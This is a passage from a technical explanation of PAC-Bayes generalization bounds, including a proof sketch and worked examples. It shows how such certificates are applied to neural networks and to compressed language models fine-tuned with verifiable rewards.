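All of these limits apply to a class of N hypotheses if ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), and Occam weights extend them to countable classes. Neither helps with a continuum of hypotheses, such as the weight vectors of a neural network, and both charge the full price for hypotheses that are nearly the same. PAC-Bayes bounds deal with both problems by letting the learner return a distribution Q over hypotheses, called the posterior. To classify an input, it draws a hypothesis from Q at random. Let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the averages of L(h) and L̂(h) over Q, and let P be a distribution fixed before seeing the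 data, called the prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses drawn from Q. García-Pérez and colleagues credit the bound to Langford and Seeger in 2001, with a small improvement by Maurer in 2004.

If P gives equal weight to N hypotheses, KL(Q‖P) is ln N when Q puts all its weight on one of them and ln(N/M) when Q spreads its weight evenly over M of them. In the earlier example with a million thresholds, if Q is spread evenly over the 1,000 thresholds nearest to ERM's choice, KL(Q‖P) is 6.9 and the random choice of threshold changes the prediction on only about 0.025% of inputs. For n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, K is then 16.4, slightly less than the union bound's 16.8. With a trillion thresholds and Q spread over a billion of them, K stays at 16.4 but the union bound's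 value rises to 30.6.

The first of the proof's four steps bounds the average of exp(n·kl(L̂(h), p)) over samples for a single h with risk p. The probability that h makes exactly k mistakes is at most exp(−n·kl(k/n, p)), so each of the n + 1 possible values of k contributes at most 1 to the average. The average is therefore at most n + 1, and Maurer's more careful count lowers this bound to 2√n.

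Second, average over h drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the average over both is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the sample is such that

E_P[exp(n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)))] ≤ 2√n/δ.

Third, switch from P to Q. For any function f of the hypothesis, E_P[exp(f)] equals E_Q[exp(f − ln(Q/P))] when Q and P give weight to the same hypotheses. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms,

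E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

Setting f = n·kl(L̂(h), L(h)) in the inequality bounds the average of kl over Q. The inequality holds for every Q on the same sample, so the learner may choose Q after seeing the data. Because kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) is at most the average of kl over Q.

Replacing a union bound with an average over P increases K by ln(2√n), which is 6.4 for n = 100,000. Seldin notes that the Occam's razor bound avoids this extra term.

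### Certificates for neural networks

In a neural network, P and Q are usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have standard deviation σ in every weight and their centres are a distance r apart, KL(Q‖P) is r²/(2σ²). A network whose predictions change little when a lot of noise is added to its weights allows a larger σ and so gets a smaller K, however many weights it has. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits the first useful certificate of this kind to Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 trained a three-layer network on MNIST handwritten digits to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound.

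García-Pérez and colleagues also minimise the bound during training, and they use the kl form, which is a first-order inequality. The gain can be large when the observed error is small. Suppose a network has an observed error of 2% and K/n is 0.02, as with K = 1,200 and 60,000 training images. The Hoeffding form L̂ + √(K/(2n)) limits the risk to 12%. Their explicit form with both terms limits it to 6.8%, and inverting kl numerically gives 6.2%. When the observed error is large, the order can reverse, and they find the Hoeffding form tighter than the other explicit forms over much of the range.

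They acknowledge that such bounds remain significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. A common remedy is to train the prior on part of the data. But they note that on the image data set CIFAR-10, the posterior then barely moves from the prior, so the method amounts to a train–test split.

Language models have far more weights, so their certificates rely on compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion parameters. They trained it by rewarding answers that a program could verify, in four domains with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems each. The hypothesis is the change to the original weights, and its Occam weight depends on how many bits it takes to store that change.

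A language model samples its answers, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues treat this randomness as noise that could be drawn in advance. At each step the model outputs the token with the highest score after adding the noise, so an answer is a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the hypothesis. The usual argument then applies to both the problems and the noise. With 64 answers per problem, the error from the noise was negligible.

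The bound does not depend on how the learner found the hypothesis, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a large update freely, then trained a tiny one to imitate it and rounded its numbers to five levels. The tiny update kept 84–97% of the larger one's accuracy and was on average 14,796 times as compressible. The guarantee covers only the compressed model. At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below that model's observed accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

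They used Hoeffding's inequality, not a first-order one. In three of the domains, the penalty for generalising from the training problems was 7 to 8 points. How much the kl inequality would have reduced this penalty depends on the model's error rate. When the penalty under Hoeffding's inequality is 7.5 points, the kl inequality gives 7.5 points at an observed error of 50%, 5.1 points at 10% and 2.3 points at 1%.

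Testing on fresh problems would give a tighter guarantee than any of these. Zhu and colleagues' theorem for a separate test set has no complexity term, provided the model is chosen without looking at the test problems. With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, its penalty is 2.4 points. A guarantee computed from the training data is mainly useful when there are no problems to spare for testing.

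*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives even looser bounds. They apply to the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token. Uniform guessing needs 15.62 bits with GPT-2 Small's vocabulary and 17.97 with Gemma-2B's. With 200,000 calibration samples, GPT-2 Small had an observed loss of 7.37 bits and a bound of 14.84, and Gemma-2B had 6.43 and 13.60. A loss of 7.37 bits is equivalent to choosing among 165 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 14.84 bits to choosing among about 29,000. With 32,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small was 20.11 bits, which is worse than uniform guessing.

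Like the other bounds, a certificate holds only for new data from the same distribution as the sample, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. A labelled sample from a different distribution can provide a guarantee for that distribution, but then the training data no longer matter.
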